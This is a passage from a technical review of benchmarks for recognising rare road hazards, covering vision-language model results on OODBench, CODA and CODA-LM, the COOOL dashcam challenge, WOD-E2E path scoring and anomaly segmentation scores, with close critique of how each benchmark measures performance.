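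| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 88.0 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 74.5 | 30.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 | 89.1 | 51.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 93.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 94.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 93.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 88.3 | 49.6 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 93.1 | 65.9 |
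| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 95.7 | 71.0 |

Every model's accuracy is more than 20 points lower on the OOD-H group than on the ID group. GPT-4o confirms 95.7 per cent of the ID objects and 71.0 per cent of the OOD-H objects, the highest OOD-H recall of the ten models. All ten date from 2024 or early 2025 and have since had successors.

Lin and colleagues write that accuracy falls from OOD-S to OOD-H for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL's pooled accuracy rises from 64.7 to 68.7. It rises because the mix of questions changes. Models do worst on LVIS, which supplies 27 per cent of the OOD-S questions but only 13 per cent of the OOD-H questions. Within each of the four collections, Qwen2.5-VL does worse on OOD-H than on OOD-S. On nuScenes, for example, it scores 60.1 on OOD-H and 63.8 on OOD-S.

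### Results on road images

The two driving sets give very different results. On nuScenes, the models miss many more of the weakly recognised objects.

| Model, on nuScenes | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD-S | Accuracy, OOD-H | Recall, ID | Recall, OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.4 | 62.7 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.4 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 76.1 | 58.7 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 9.1 |
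| InternVL2-8B | 89.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 83.9 | 37.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 82.7 | 70.1 | 36.2 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 88.8 | 69.6 | 61.7 | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.7 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 90.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.6 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 83.7 | 34.0 |
| Gemini | 90.4 | 77.3 | 57.0 | 91.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 74.9 | 58.9 | 94.8 | 65.1 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. DeepSeek-VL2-Small has a higher OOD-H accuracy than InternVL2.5 (51.7 against 36.2), but it confirms only 9 per cent of the objects, compared with 42 per cent for InternVL2.5. DeepSeek-VL2-Small answers "no" to almost every question, and half of those answers are correct. InternVL2.5 more often gives two consistent but wrong answers, which score nothing, although a vehicle would miss the object in either case.

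| Model, on Cityscapes | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD-S | Accuracy, OOD-H | Recall, ID | Recall, OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 81.2 | 78.2 | 66.8 | 86.4 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 91.7 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 87.6 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 81.0 | 77.4 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 31.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 96.0 | 86.9 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.5 | 86.9 | 72.3 | 94.8 | 67.9 |
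| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.4 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 96.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.8 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 93.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.8 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemini | 96.9 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 98.1 | 87.2 |

Cityscapes is probably easier because many of its classes are large parts of the scene, such as buildings and pavements. Asking whether a street contains these has little to do with hazards. The nuScenes list consists almost entirely of road users and movable objects, many of them small or far away, so its figures are more relevant to driving, but they come from only 150 short recordings.

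The researchers also asked the models to count objects and to say which of two classes had more members. In this test, GPT-4o confirmed the presence of 92.9 per cent of ID objects on nuScenes but gave the right count for only 36.2 per cent. For OOD-H objects, the figures were 68.8 and 38.3 per cent. GPT-4o was no worse at counting weakly recognised objects on nuScenes, perhaps because a street may contain a dozen cars but only one or two wheelchairs. On Cityscapes, its counting accuracy fell from 36.4 per cent for ID objects to 24.6 per cent for OOD-H objects.

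### Step-by-step prompts and larger models

Lin and colleagues repeated the test but prompted the models to work through the information step by step. On OOD-H items, accuracy rose from 63.5 to 73.5 for Gemini, from 59.1 to 69.3 for InternVL2 and from 58.5 to 67.1 for InternVL2.5. Other models gained little or got worse. GPT-4o's accuracy on ID items dropped from 92.0 to 78.1, and Llama-3.2's from 92.7 to 74.5.

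The gains came from the negated question, which Gemini answered correctly 61 per cent of the time before and 82 per cent after, rather than from finding more objects. Recall on OOD-H items fell from 65.9 to 65.1 for Gemini and from 51.9 to 48.3 for InternVL2. Reasoning in steps seems to have helped these models handle the word "not", which would not help a vehicle detect a pedestrian it had overlooked.

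Lin and colleagues suggest that some models got worse because reasoning from a mistaken first impression reinforces the mistake. The scoring method may also have contributed, since the software searched each reply for the word "yes" or "no", and a long chain of reasoning can easily contain both.

Considering recall also changes the conclusion about model size. The researchers compared the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL on the OOD-H items.

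| Images | Accuracy, 2B | Accuracy, 7B | Recall, 2B | Recall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 80.6 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 68.8 |
| LVIS | 41.7 | 49.1 | 28.3 | 51.9 |
| nuScenes | 64.0 | 57.6 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| Cityscapes | 81.2 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 64.7 |

The smaller model is more accurate on three of the four collections, and Lin and colleagues conclude that scale does not reliably help. But the larger model confirms more objects on all four, although the difference on Cityscapes is tiny. The smaller model leads in accuracy because it does better on negated questions. On nuScenes it answers 92 per cent of them correctly, against 73 per cent for the larger model. One pair of models is too little evidence to settle how size affects recall, but these results don't show that a larger model misses just as many objects.

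### Does the selection make the result inevitable?

The researchers chose the OOD items for their low CLIP and BLIP-2 scores. Several of the tested VLMs use CLIP or a similar image encoder, so they might fail on these items simply because they share the scoring models' weaknesses. The size of the gap would then depend partly on how the researchers built the test.

The results by encoder only weakly support this objection. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, which Lin and colleagues list as using CLIP encoders, lose 21.6 and 23.9 points from ID to OOD-H. The other eight models lose between 21.7 and 33.2. If a shared encoder were the main cause, the first two should lose the most. However, some of the other encoders, such as the SigLIP encoders in the DeepSeek models, also learned by matching images with text.

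On COCO, Lin and colleagues selected new items using GroupViT and LiT as scorers instead of CLIP and BLIP-2. Accuracy changed little, going from 73.7 to 75.9 for GPT-4o and staying at 67.0 for Gemini, so the result doesn't depend on one particular pair of scorers. But GroupViT and LiT are image-text models too, so blind spots common to all such models would remain.

The number of scorers is a more serious concern. The researchers tried one to four, and most of the VLMs were least accurate with two. They chose two because they considered the resulting items closest to what is OOD for VLMs. This reasoning is partly circular, since they treat low accuracy as evidence that the items are OOD and then report low accuracy on OOD items.

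Lin and colleagues reply that their items differ from ordinary hard examples. They ran YOLOv8, a detector with a fixed class list, on COCO and gave each detected region a hardness score of (1 − p)² × (−log p), where p is the detector's confidence in its top prediction. A prediction with p = 0.9 scores about 0.001, and one with p = 0.3 scores about 0.59. They kept the hardest regions of each class and asked nine VLMs the same kind of questions about them.

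The two sets of items were hard for different models. On the detector's hard examples, Gemini lost 6.0 points compared with ID items and LLaVA-NeXT lost 33.2. Losses on the OOD-H items from COCO varied less, from 11.8 to 27.7 points. Models that did badly on one set tended to do better on the other (correlation −0.65), but with nine models this falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD-H pairs, about 4 per cent, were also among the hard examples.

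This comparison does not answer the objection. The objects that are hard for CLIP-like scorers differ from those that are hard for YOLOv8, as would be expected if each set reflected the tool that selected it. Some of the hard examples may also be mislabelled. As Lin and colleagues describe the procedure, it takes the class from the detector's least confident guesses, so a VLM may be right to answer that such an object is absent.

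Their check of training data is more informative. They flagged image-class pairs in COCO by the same rules, then looked up whether the training texts for those images mention the flagged class. They did this for 50 open models whose training sources are public. For 49 of them, they estimate with 95 per cent confidence that the texts mention the class in no more than 5 per cent of the pairs. This supports the claim that training texts rarely name these objects in these pictures. It doesn't show that bicycles or benches are unfamiliar to the models, which saw many other examples with captions that named them. Many of the 50 are different sizes of the same model, and the check did not cover road images.

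Other OOD tests have their own difficulties. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that most of the image distortions in an older robustness test, such as blur and compression errors, are no longer OOD for models trained on web images, which already contain them. In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped their tests by kind of image: synthetic pictures, natural changes in the data, and specialised images such as medical scans. They found that models struggled outside common training domains. The models they tested include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, which date from about the same period as those in OODBench. Their result makes it less likely that models perform poorly on unusual images only because CLIP was used to select the images, but results on medical scans and pictures of molecules are poor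 evidence of how well models recognise a half-hidden pedestrian.

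## Tests on collected images and videos of rare road hazards

The nuScenes validation scenes contain 8 strollers and 3 animals, too few to show how well a model recognises either. Researchers have therefore searched larger collections of recordings for unusual hazards and built tests from what they found. CODA and CODA-LM use street images, COOOL uses dashcam videos, and WOD-E2E uses recordings from Waymo's vehicles. Depending on the test, a model has to draw boxes around objects, write descriptions, pick the hazard from a set of boxed objects or plan a path.

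### How researchers selected the CODA images

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) took images from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a set of about a million scenes from Chinese cities. To qualify, an object had to block, or be about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. It also had to be novel, meaning that it belonged to no common class or was an unusual example of one. The common classes, taken from the driving dataset SODA10M, were pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

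The researchers started from existing labels of uncommon objects in KITTI and nuScenes. ONCE was too large to search by hand, so they used software to narrow it down.

1. The software removes ground-level points from the lidar scan and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It projects each group onto the camera image as a box, leaving out groups that are very small or far away.
3. A segmentation model discards boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and trees.
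4. A detector trained on millions of similar scenes looks for common objects, and the software discards every box that overlaps one of its detections.

About a tenth of the scenes remained. People then chose 1,057 of them, corrected the boxes and added hazards that the software had missed. With the images from KITTI and nuScenes, CODA has 1,500 images and 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes.

The last filtering step affects how to read the results because it removes cars that the detector recognised and keeps cars that it missed. Li and colleagues wanted to keep these hard examples, but as a result, many of the common objects in CODA are ones that a detector had already missed. CODA therefore lacks a matched set of common objects, with cars and pedestrians of similar size, distance and visibility chosen regardless of whether a detector could find them.

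In CODA, "novel" means that SODA10M has no class for an object, not that the object is rare. Most of the labelled objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. In nuScenes, cones and barriers belong to the group with the most training examples. Recall on CODA's novel classes therefore depends far more on detecting cones than on detecting dogs.

### Detector recall on CODA

Li and colleagues scored detectors by average recall (AR), which averages recall over a range of overlap thresholds starting at 0.5. They preferred it to AP because the annotators labelled only the hazards, so a correct box around an ordinary parked car would have counted as a false positive under AP.

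The table shows five of their results. The detectors date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Detector | Training data | AR on that dataset | AR on CODA, common classes | AR on CODA, novel classes | Recall on novel classes at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 27.5 | 9.7 | 17.7 |
| Deformable DETR | BDD100K | 42.3 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
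| Cascade R-CNN (Swin) | BDD100K | 43.5 | 31.0 | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 29.5 | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

Even at the most lenient overlap threshold, none of the five detectors found as many as a fifth of the novel objects. ORE found the fewest in the table, even though it can report an object as "unknown". ORE's class list is shorter than that of BDD100K, another driving dataset, and Li and colleagues attribute the BDD100K detectors' better results to their longer list.

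The scoring did not require detectors to name novel objects correctly. For a detector trained on BDD100K, a box from any class outside the common ones counted as finding a novel object, so a "traffic sign" box that fitted a dog would have counted. Recall also doesn't penalise false alarms. Over all CODA objects, the RetinaNet in the first row reached an AR of 12.8, the highest in the study. When limited to ten boxes per image, it reached 4.8, barely more than the 4.5 of a standard Cascade R-CNN trained on the same data.

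In each row, AR is much lower for the novel classes than for the common ones, but the difference does not measure the effect of rarity alone. The common objects are unusually hard examples, which narrows the gap, while the novel ones include many small cones, which may widen it. Both groups come from cities and cameras absent from the detectors' training data, so covariate shift lowers AR for both.

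In a side experiment, Li and colleagues compared the selection software with a detector, Faster R-CNN, on the KITTI images, which people had selected without the software. At an overlap of 0.5, the software found 44.9 per cent of the large hazards and Faster R-CNN found 8.3 per cent. For medium-sized hazards, the figures were 23.8 and 6.7 per cent. Lidar can evidently locate many objects for which a camera detector has no class, although recall doesn't show how many false boxes the software also produced.

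### From boxes to descriptions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, turned an enlarged CODA into a test for VLMs called CODA-LM. It has 9,768 images, of which 500 form the test set, and three tasks:

- **General perception.** The model describes everything in the scene that affects driving and explains why.
- **Regional perception.** The model describes one object inside a red rectangle and explains why it matters.
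- **Driving suggestion.** The model recommends what the vehicle should do.

GPT-4V drafted the reference answers, and human annotators corrected them. When asked for plain text, GPT-4V tended to describe the conspicuous objects and skip small obstacles, so the researchers had it fill in a form with separate entries for vehicles, vulnerable road users, signs, lights, cones, barriers and other objects.

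Regional perception comes closest to measuring whether a model can recognise a rare object. But the rectangle shows the model where the object is, so a model that scores well might not have noticed the object unprompted. A model may also score badly on an object it can recognise. When Chen and colleagues gave the position as coordinates instead of drawing the rectangle, GPT-4V's score fell from 56.3 to 12.9 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 42.4 to 18.4. The objects were the same, so the models must often have described the wrong part of the picture.

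### Grading by a language model

GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference, without seeing the image. Chen and colleagues multiply the average grade by ten, so the lowest possible score is 10. MiniGPT-v2, an early open model, scored exactly 10.0 for its driving suggestions, which means every suggestion received the lowest grade.

To check GPT-4 as a grader, the researchers had both GPT-4 and people choose the better of two models' answers for each of 50 test samples. GPT-4 agreed with people in 83.7 per cent of cases for general perception, 85.7 for regional perception and 89.8 for driving suggestions. These percentages match 41, 42 and 44 agreements out of 49. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate for general perception could be between about 71 and 91 per cent.

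Chen and colleagues conclude that a grader agrees better with people when it doesn't see the image. GPT-4V did clearly worse when it graded with the image alone, agreeing with people in 69 to 76 per cent of comparisons. With both the image and the reference answers, it agreed in 79.6, 79.6 and 87.8 per cent, or 39, 39 and 43 out of 49. The text-only grader therefore beat that version by only one to three comparisons per task. The reference answer seems to help the grader, but the evidence doesn't show that leaving out the image also helps.

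Agreement about which of two answers is better also does little to show whether a grade of 8 is deserved. The instructions for grading driving suggestions include a sample answer that calls a motorcyclist a "bicycle rider". It gets an 8 because its advice to maintain speed and watch the rider is otherwise sound. A similar example for general perception also gets an 8, although it leaves out a directional sign and puts a vehicle in the wrong place. The grader does penalise larger errors, giving a 2 to an answer that overlooks riders and traffic cones and describes pedestrians who aren't there.

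For regional perception, GPT-4 is instructed to grade answers on "text similarity and relevance", and the instructions do not mention whether the object's name is right. In one published example, the marked object is a bollard, but GPT-4V calls it a traffic cone. Most of a typical description of a cone (it guides traffic, and drivers should keep clear of it) also fits a bollard, so a fluent answer with the wrong name could earn a fairly high grade. The error matters because a bollard, unlike a cone, does not give way when a vehicle hits it. Human annotators reviewed GPT-4's grades, which should catch some of these cases, but they used the same lenient criteria.

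The reference answers may also bias the scores toward GPT-4V, because its choice of objects and its phrasing could have survived the human corrections. Among the untrained models, GPT-4V scores highest for general perception and driving suggestions, but not for regional perception. One reason may be that each object's name was printed above its rectangle when GPT-4V drafted the regional perception references, but not when it was tested.

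### Scores by kind of object

Chen and colleagues publish regional perception scores for seven groups of objects. The table shows six of their eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | All | Vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Signs | Lights | Cones | Barriers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 51.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 69.6 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 53.6 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 46.5 |
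| GPT-4V | 56.3 | 60.9 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5-8B | 57.2 | 61.9 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 66.6 | 35.4 | 58.8 |
| InternVL-1.5-20B | 61.5 | 63.8 | 53.1 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 80.3 | 46.9 | 57.1 |
| CODA-VLM | 77.7 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 73.3 | 86.2 | 78.7 | 68.8 |

The "other" group contains animals and debris. In this table, ten of the eleven models score 3 to 10 points lower on it than on vehicles, while Gemini-Pro scores higher. These gaps are far smaller than the one between common and rare classes in the detector tests on nuScenes.

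These results do not show that VLMs have nearly closed the gap. The vehicles here are themselves hazards selected for CODA, so they are probably harder to recognise than ordinary traffic. The rectangle marks the object, so the model does not have to find it. The "other" category combines animals and debris with dustbins and traffic islands, so there is no separate score for the dogs.

Several models do relatively poorly on people. GPT-4V, for example, scores 12.6 points lower on vulnerable road users than on the "other" group, perhaps because CODA includes pedestrians and cyclists only if they are unusual in some way or hard to see.

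Some columns average the grades of very few objects. Grades are whole numbers, and every average for traffic lights is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that the test included nine traffic lights. The averages for the "other" group are consistent with 152 objects.

CODA-VLM, the researchers' own model, is a version of LLaVA trained on the remaining 9,268 images. It leads in every column shown, but its score for the "other" group is 10 points below its score for vehicles. On a subset of the test, an hour and a half of training on this data alone raised its general perception score from 15.8 to 53.4. It seems unlikely that the model's perception became three times as good in that time. Some of the gain must come from learning the form of the reference answers, which cover the expected groups of objects and explain each one.

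### The 2024 challenge and later systems

CODA-LM became the basis of a public competition in 2024. *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 submissions from 56 registered teams. In *RAC3*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) list the three winners' scores beside those of other systems, including their own.

| System | Underlying model | Method | General | Regional | Suggestion | Mean |
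|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4V | GPT-4V | none | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| CODA-VLM | LLaVA-1.5 | further training | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| NexusAD (third place) | InternVL2-26B | further training, retrieval | 57.6 | 84.3 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| OpenDriver (second place) | MiniCPM-8B | further training, retrieval | 54.4 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
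| FNN | GPT-4 | step-by-step prompts | 59.0 | 84.4 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| llmforad (first place) | LLaVA-NeXT-7B and GPT-4 | further training | 58.7 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| RAC3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | retrieval, step-by-step prompts | 64.3 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

RAC3 leaves the underlying VLM unchanged and supplies it with a worked example. Wang and colleagues store the 4,884 training images of CODA-LM with their descriptions. They trained a separate model to convert each stored image and text into a vector, placing matching images and texts close together. For a new image, the software finds the stored case whose image and text fit best. The VLM then receives that case, followed by the new image, and must answer by comparing the two step by step. This raised the mean score of Qwen2.5-VL from 47.9 to 74.5.

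The example could help in two ways. If the stored picture shows a similar hazard, its description may give the VLM a name it would not have found otherwise. Any example also shows the VLM how long an answer should be, which objects to cover and how to justify them. Replacing the best match with a random example would separate the two effects, because a random example shows only the form of an answer.

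FNN's result suggests that form matters a great deal. FNN only prompts a GPT-4 model, with no further training or retrieved examples, and scores 84.4 for regional perception, against 56.3 for GPT-4V with the standard prompt. Better prompts may well help a model examine an image more carefully, but a gain of 28 points without any new knowledge of hazards means that the lower score did not measure what the model could recognise.

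The systems from NexusAD down to RAC3 also score within 1.5 points of one another on regional perception, but their scores for driving suggestions range from 65.0 to 74.6. The table has no separate scores for animals or debris, so it doesn't show whether any of the progress since CODA-VLM was on the rarest objects. A retrieval system should do best on hazards that resemble those in its database, and here the stored and test images come from the same collection. A vehicle in another country may meet a hazard with no near match in the database.

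### COOOL: picking out the hazard in a dashcam video

Unlike CODA's still images, the videos in COOOL show how drivers react to hazards. AlShami and colleagues collected over 200 of these dashcam videos. The hazards include the kangaroos and wild boars mentioned earlier, plastic bags, smoke, and ordinary cars and pedestrians.

Annotators labelled every object of interest in every frame, producing more than 100,000 vehicle labels and 40,000 animal labels. Each label is a box in one frame, so the same animal is counted again in every frame where it appears. At 30 frames per second, about 130 ten-second appearances would account for all 40,000 animal labels.

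The 2024 competition had three tasks:

- decide for each frame whether the driver has begun to react
- decide which of the labelled objects are hazards
- name the hazards

Entrants received the boxes along with the videos, so their systems did not have to locate objects such as the kangaroo. For the second task, the organisers divided the number of correctly chosen objects by the number of true hazards or the number of chosen objects, whichever was larger. If the kangaroo is the only hazard and a system chooses it along with four other objects, the system scores 0.2. The final score is the mean of the three task scores.

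Thirty-two teams entered, and the winner scored 0.573 on the final test videos. *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the system that came second, with 0.518.

| Task | Organisers' baseline | Second-place system |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reaction | 0.584 | 0.821 |
| Choosing the hazards | 0.221 | 0.570 |
| Naming the hazards | 0.009 | 0.162 |
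| Mean | 0.271 | 0.518 |

The second-place system earned more than half of its total score by timing the driver's reaction. It did this without any knowledge of objects, by looking for sudden changes in the size of the bounding boxes and in the motion of the picture. The task is also easier than a score of 0.821 suggests, because marking the driver as having reacted in every frame scores 0.688.

Picek and colleagues chose the hazards by elimination. An image classifier gave each object one of 100 everyday labels, and the system treated everything as a hazard except pickup trucks, buses, motorcycles, tanks and clouds. Tanks and clouds were excluded because the classifier often gave those labels to small vehicles, especially at night. "Shark" and "seal" were also among its ten most frequent labels, at about 2 per cent each. These mistakes do no harm here, because neither label is excluded and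 the object still counts as a hazard. Marking every object as a hazard scored 0.355, and excluding ordinary vehicles and objects that barely moved across the picture raised the score to 0.570. However, the method also excludes a car when the car is the hazard.

Naming the objects was much harder. Picek and colleagues gave Molmo-7B, an open VLM, the five largest crops of each object, asked for the most likely class names, and kept the five most frequent words. This method still scored only 0.162. Asking for a short sentence instead scored 0.069.

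The low figures partly reflect how answers were marked. AlShami and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it contains the annotators' class label, so a correct synonym scores nothing. CODA-LM's grader has the opposite fault, as it can accept a wrong name in a plausible paragraph. The figures also partly reflect image quality, and a person might not recognise some of these animals from the crops either. More than 10,000 of the boxes measure less than 50 by 50 pixels. AlShami and colleagues describe the videos as high-definition, but Picek and colleagues found them to be of relatively low quality.

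The ranking is also somewhat uncertain. Teams had no labelled videos for development and could check their results only on a public part of the test. Picek and colleagues scored 0.799 for choosing hazards on that part, but 0.570 on the rest. The third-placed team led them by 0.688 to 0.640 on the public part and finished only 0.002 behind.

Every COOOL video contains at least one hazard, so a system never has to decide that nothing is wrong, which is the right decision for nearly all of an ordinary drive. The 2025 follow-up, *2COOOL*, partly corrects this. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) asked entrants to search driving footage from COOOL and two other collections, DADA and Nexar, for hazards and accidents, and to write an incident report on what they found. According to *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025), each clip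 has a label for "hazard", "accident" or "no incident", and a count of the animals, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles involved. Researchers can use the clips without incidents to count false alarms, and the animal counts to report results for animals separately.

### Familiar objects in odd arrangements

Some hazards involve only common objects. One example is the maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights in the tests by Loukas, Bassir and colleagues. A vehicle might obey the lights even though they aren't controlling traffic.

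Box-based tests handle such cases badly because a system can pass by boxing and naming the truck and the lights correctly, even if it doesn't recognize that the combination is unusual. CODA's rules would include the truck only if an annotator judged it unusual for its class. An open-vocabulary detector followed by a language model can in principle judge the combination, but the system that Loukas and colleagues tested relied on a search phrase written specifically for this scene.

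CODA-LM comes closer to testing this, because the model must explain how each object affects the vehicle. A more direct approach is to judge only what the vehicle does.

### WOD-E2E: judging the planned path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare situations from Waymo's vehicles. Each includes views from eight cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and a general instruction to go left, right or straight on. A model has to output the vehicle's path for the next five seconds. Several of the leading entries are VLMs that write the path as text.

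The researchers combined fixed rules with a language model to find the recordings. In one check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 0.1 per cent, and people then discarded about 70 per cent of that. The rules relied on labels from Waymo's software, including its object detections, so the search could miss obstacles that the software overlooked. CODA has the opposite bias because it favours objects that a detector missed.

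Each recording belongs to one of eleven types. "Foreign object debris" covers animals on the road, debris that could damage the vehicle (such as large boxes or metal), and bad road conditions such as flooding. It is one of the three largest types, along with intersections and pedestrians. The other types include construction, cyclists, special vehicles and vehicles that cut in.

People supply the standard of comparison, in four steps.

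1. A rater finds the moment at which the situation calls for a decision.
2. Software proposes up to 64 possible paths and reduces them to about a dozen that differ in speed and direction.
3. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when faults combine.

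A path whose only fault is hitting a box would keep 8 points under the fixed deductions alone. Raters would probably also mark its reaction as late, lowering its score to 6.

A model's path is then compared with the three rated ones after 3 and after 5 seconds. If it lies within a set tolerance of a rated path, it receives that path's points, s. Beyond the tolerance, the points shrink quickly:

score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

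Here r is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by its tolerance and the lengthwise error divided by its tolerance. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds. At walking pace they are half as large. The model gets the best of its three scores at each time, and these two best scores are averaged. No result can fall below 4.

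Suppose the best path, worth 10 points, steers round a box in the lane at 15 metres per second. A model's path that is 1.5 metres off to the side after 3 seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If it is back within tolerance after 5 seconds, it scores 10 there and averages 6.6. A path that is 0.9 metres off after 3 seconds still scores the full 10 at that point, although 0.9 metres can determine whether the vehicle hits the box. The score is therefore better for judging whether a model chose to go round an obstacle than whether it would have succeeded.

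| Entry, 2025 | Kind of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | image network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | VLM | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | diffusion model | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | VLM | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | diffusion model | 7.78 |
| Poutine | VLM | 7.99 |

VLMs rank both first and second to last, so this kind of model has no general advantage. Poutine leads partly because it was trained with the rater score as the reward. AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the path the vehicle actually drove, but Xu and colleagues found that this closeness is only loosely related to the rater score.

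Xu and colleagues report one average for all eleven types. An entry that scores 7.99 could do well at intersections and poorly with animals, or the reverse. The ratings for the 479 validation recordings are public and each recording is labelled with its type, so developers can calculate the separate scores themselves. These scores would be rough, because each type has about 44 recordings on average, and the score for debris would still combine deer with flooded roads. The collection also has no ordinary drives, so it can't be used to measure how much worse the same models do in rare situations.

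A good path also doesn't prove that the model detected the obstacle. Raters were told to pick a moment when the vehicle had already begun to react, and the model receives the vehicle's speed and acceleration up to that moment. If the vehicle has started to brake for a deer, a model can continue the braking without recognising the deer. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, extending the past motion works well without camera images. Running each entry with the images blanked out would show how much of its score for debris depends on detecting the debris.

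## Anomaly segmentation benchmarks: finding objects without naming them

Unlike WOD-E2E, anomaly segmentation benchmarks test detection directly by comparing the pixels a model marks as anomalous with regions that human annotators have outlined.

### From class scores to anomaly scores

Most anomaly segmenters start from an ordinary segmenter that knows the 19 Cityscapes classes. For each pixel z, it computes a raw score f(k, z) for every class k. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

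p(k | z) = exp f(k, z) / Σⱼ exp f(j, z)

The simplest anomaly score uses the maximum softmax probability:

s(z) = 1 − maxₖ p(k | z)

This works only if the network is unsure about objects it has never seen, and often it isn't. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a class that fits badly can still get a high probability if the others fit even worse. For example, with a raw score of −1 for "car" and −6 for each of the other 18 classes, the probability of "car" is 0.89 and the anomaly score is only 0.11. The opposite error occurs at the boundary between a car and a truck, where both classes may fit a pixel equally well. The pixel then gets a high anomaly score although nothing unusual is there.

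Newer methods build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes a set of masks, and here every class can reject a pixel. For each mask m, the network estimates the probability c(m, k) that the mask shows class k and, separately, the probability q(m, z) that pixel z belongs to the mask. He and colleagues use a score of this kind, adapted from a 2023 method called Mask2Anomaly:

s(z) = 1 − max [c(m, k) · q(m, z)]

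The maximum is taken over all masks and all known classes. The values of q for one pixel don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can have a low value in every mask. Suppose a horse stands on the road. The road mask has a probability of 0.98 for "road" but a value of only 0.10 at the horse's pixels, so the product is about 0.10. A second mask has a value of 0.90 there, but its most likely class is "car" at 0.30, so the product is 0.27. The anomaly score is 1 minus the larger product, or 0.73.

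RbA ("rejected by all") applies the same idea to the same network. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) explains that RbA assumes each mask proposal specialises in one class and treats whatever all the proposals reject as anomalous.

### Text as a check on false alarms

VL-Anomaly (He et al.) is designed to prevent false alarms on unusual-looking road and vegetation by linking the segmenter's image features to the names of the known classes.

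1. CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt for each of the 19 classes into a vector. The prompt consists of 16 learned vectors followed by the class name.
2. Training pulls the features of each labelled pixel towards the text vector of its class and pushes them away from the other 18. The same happens for whole masks.
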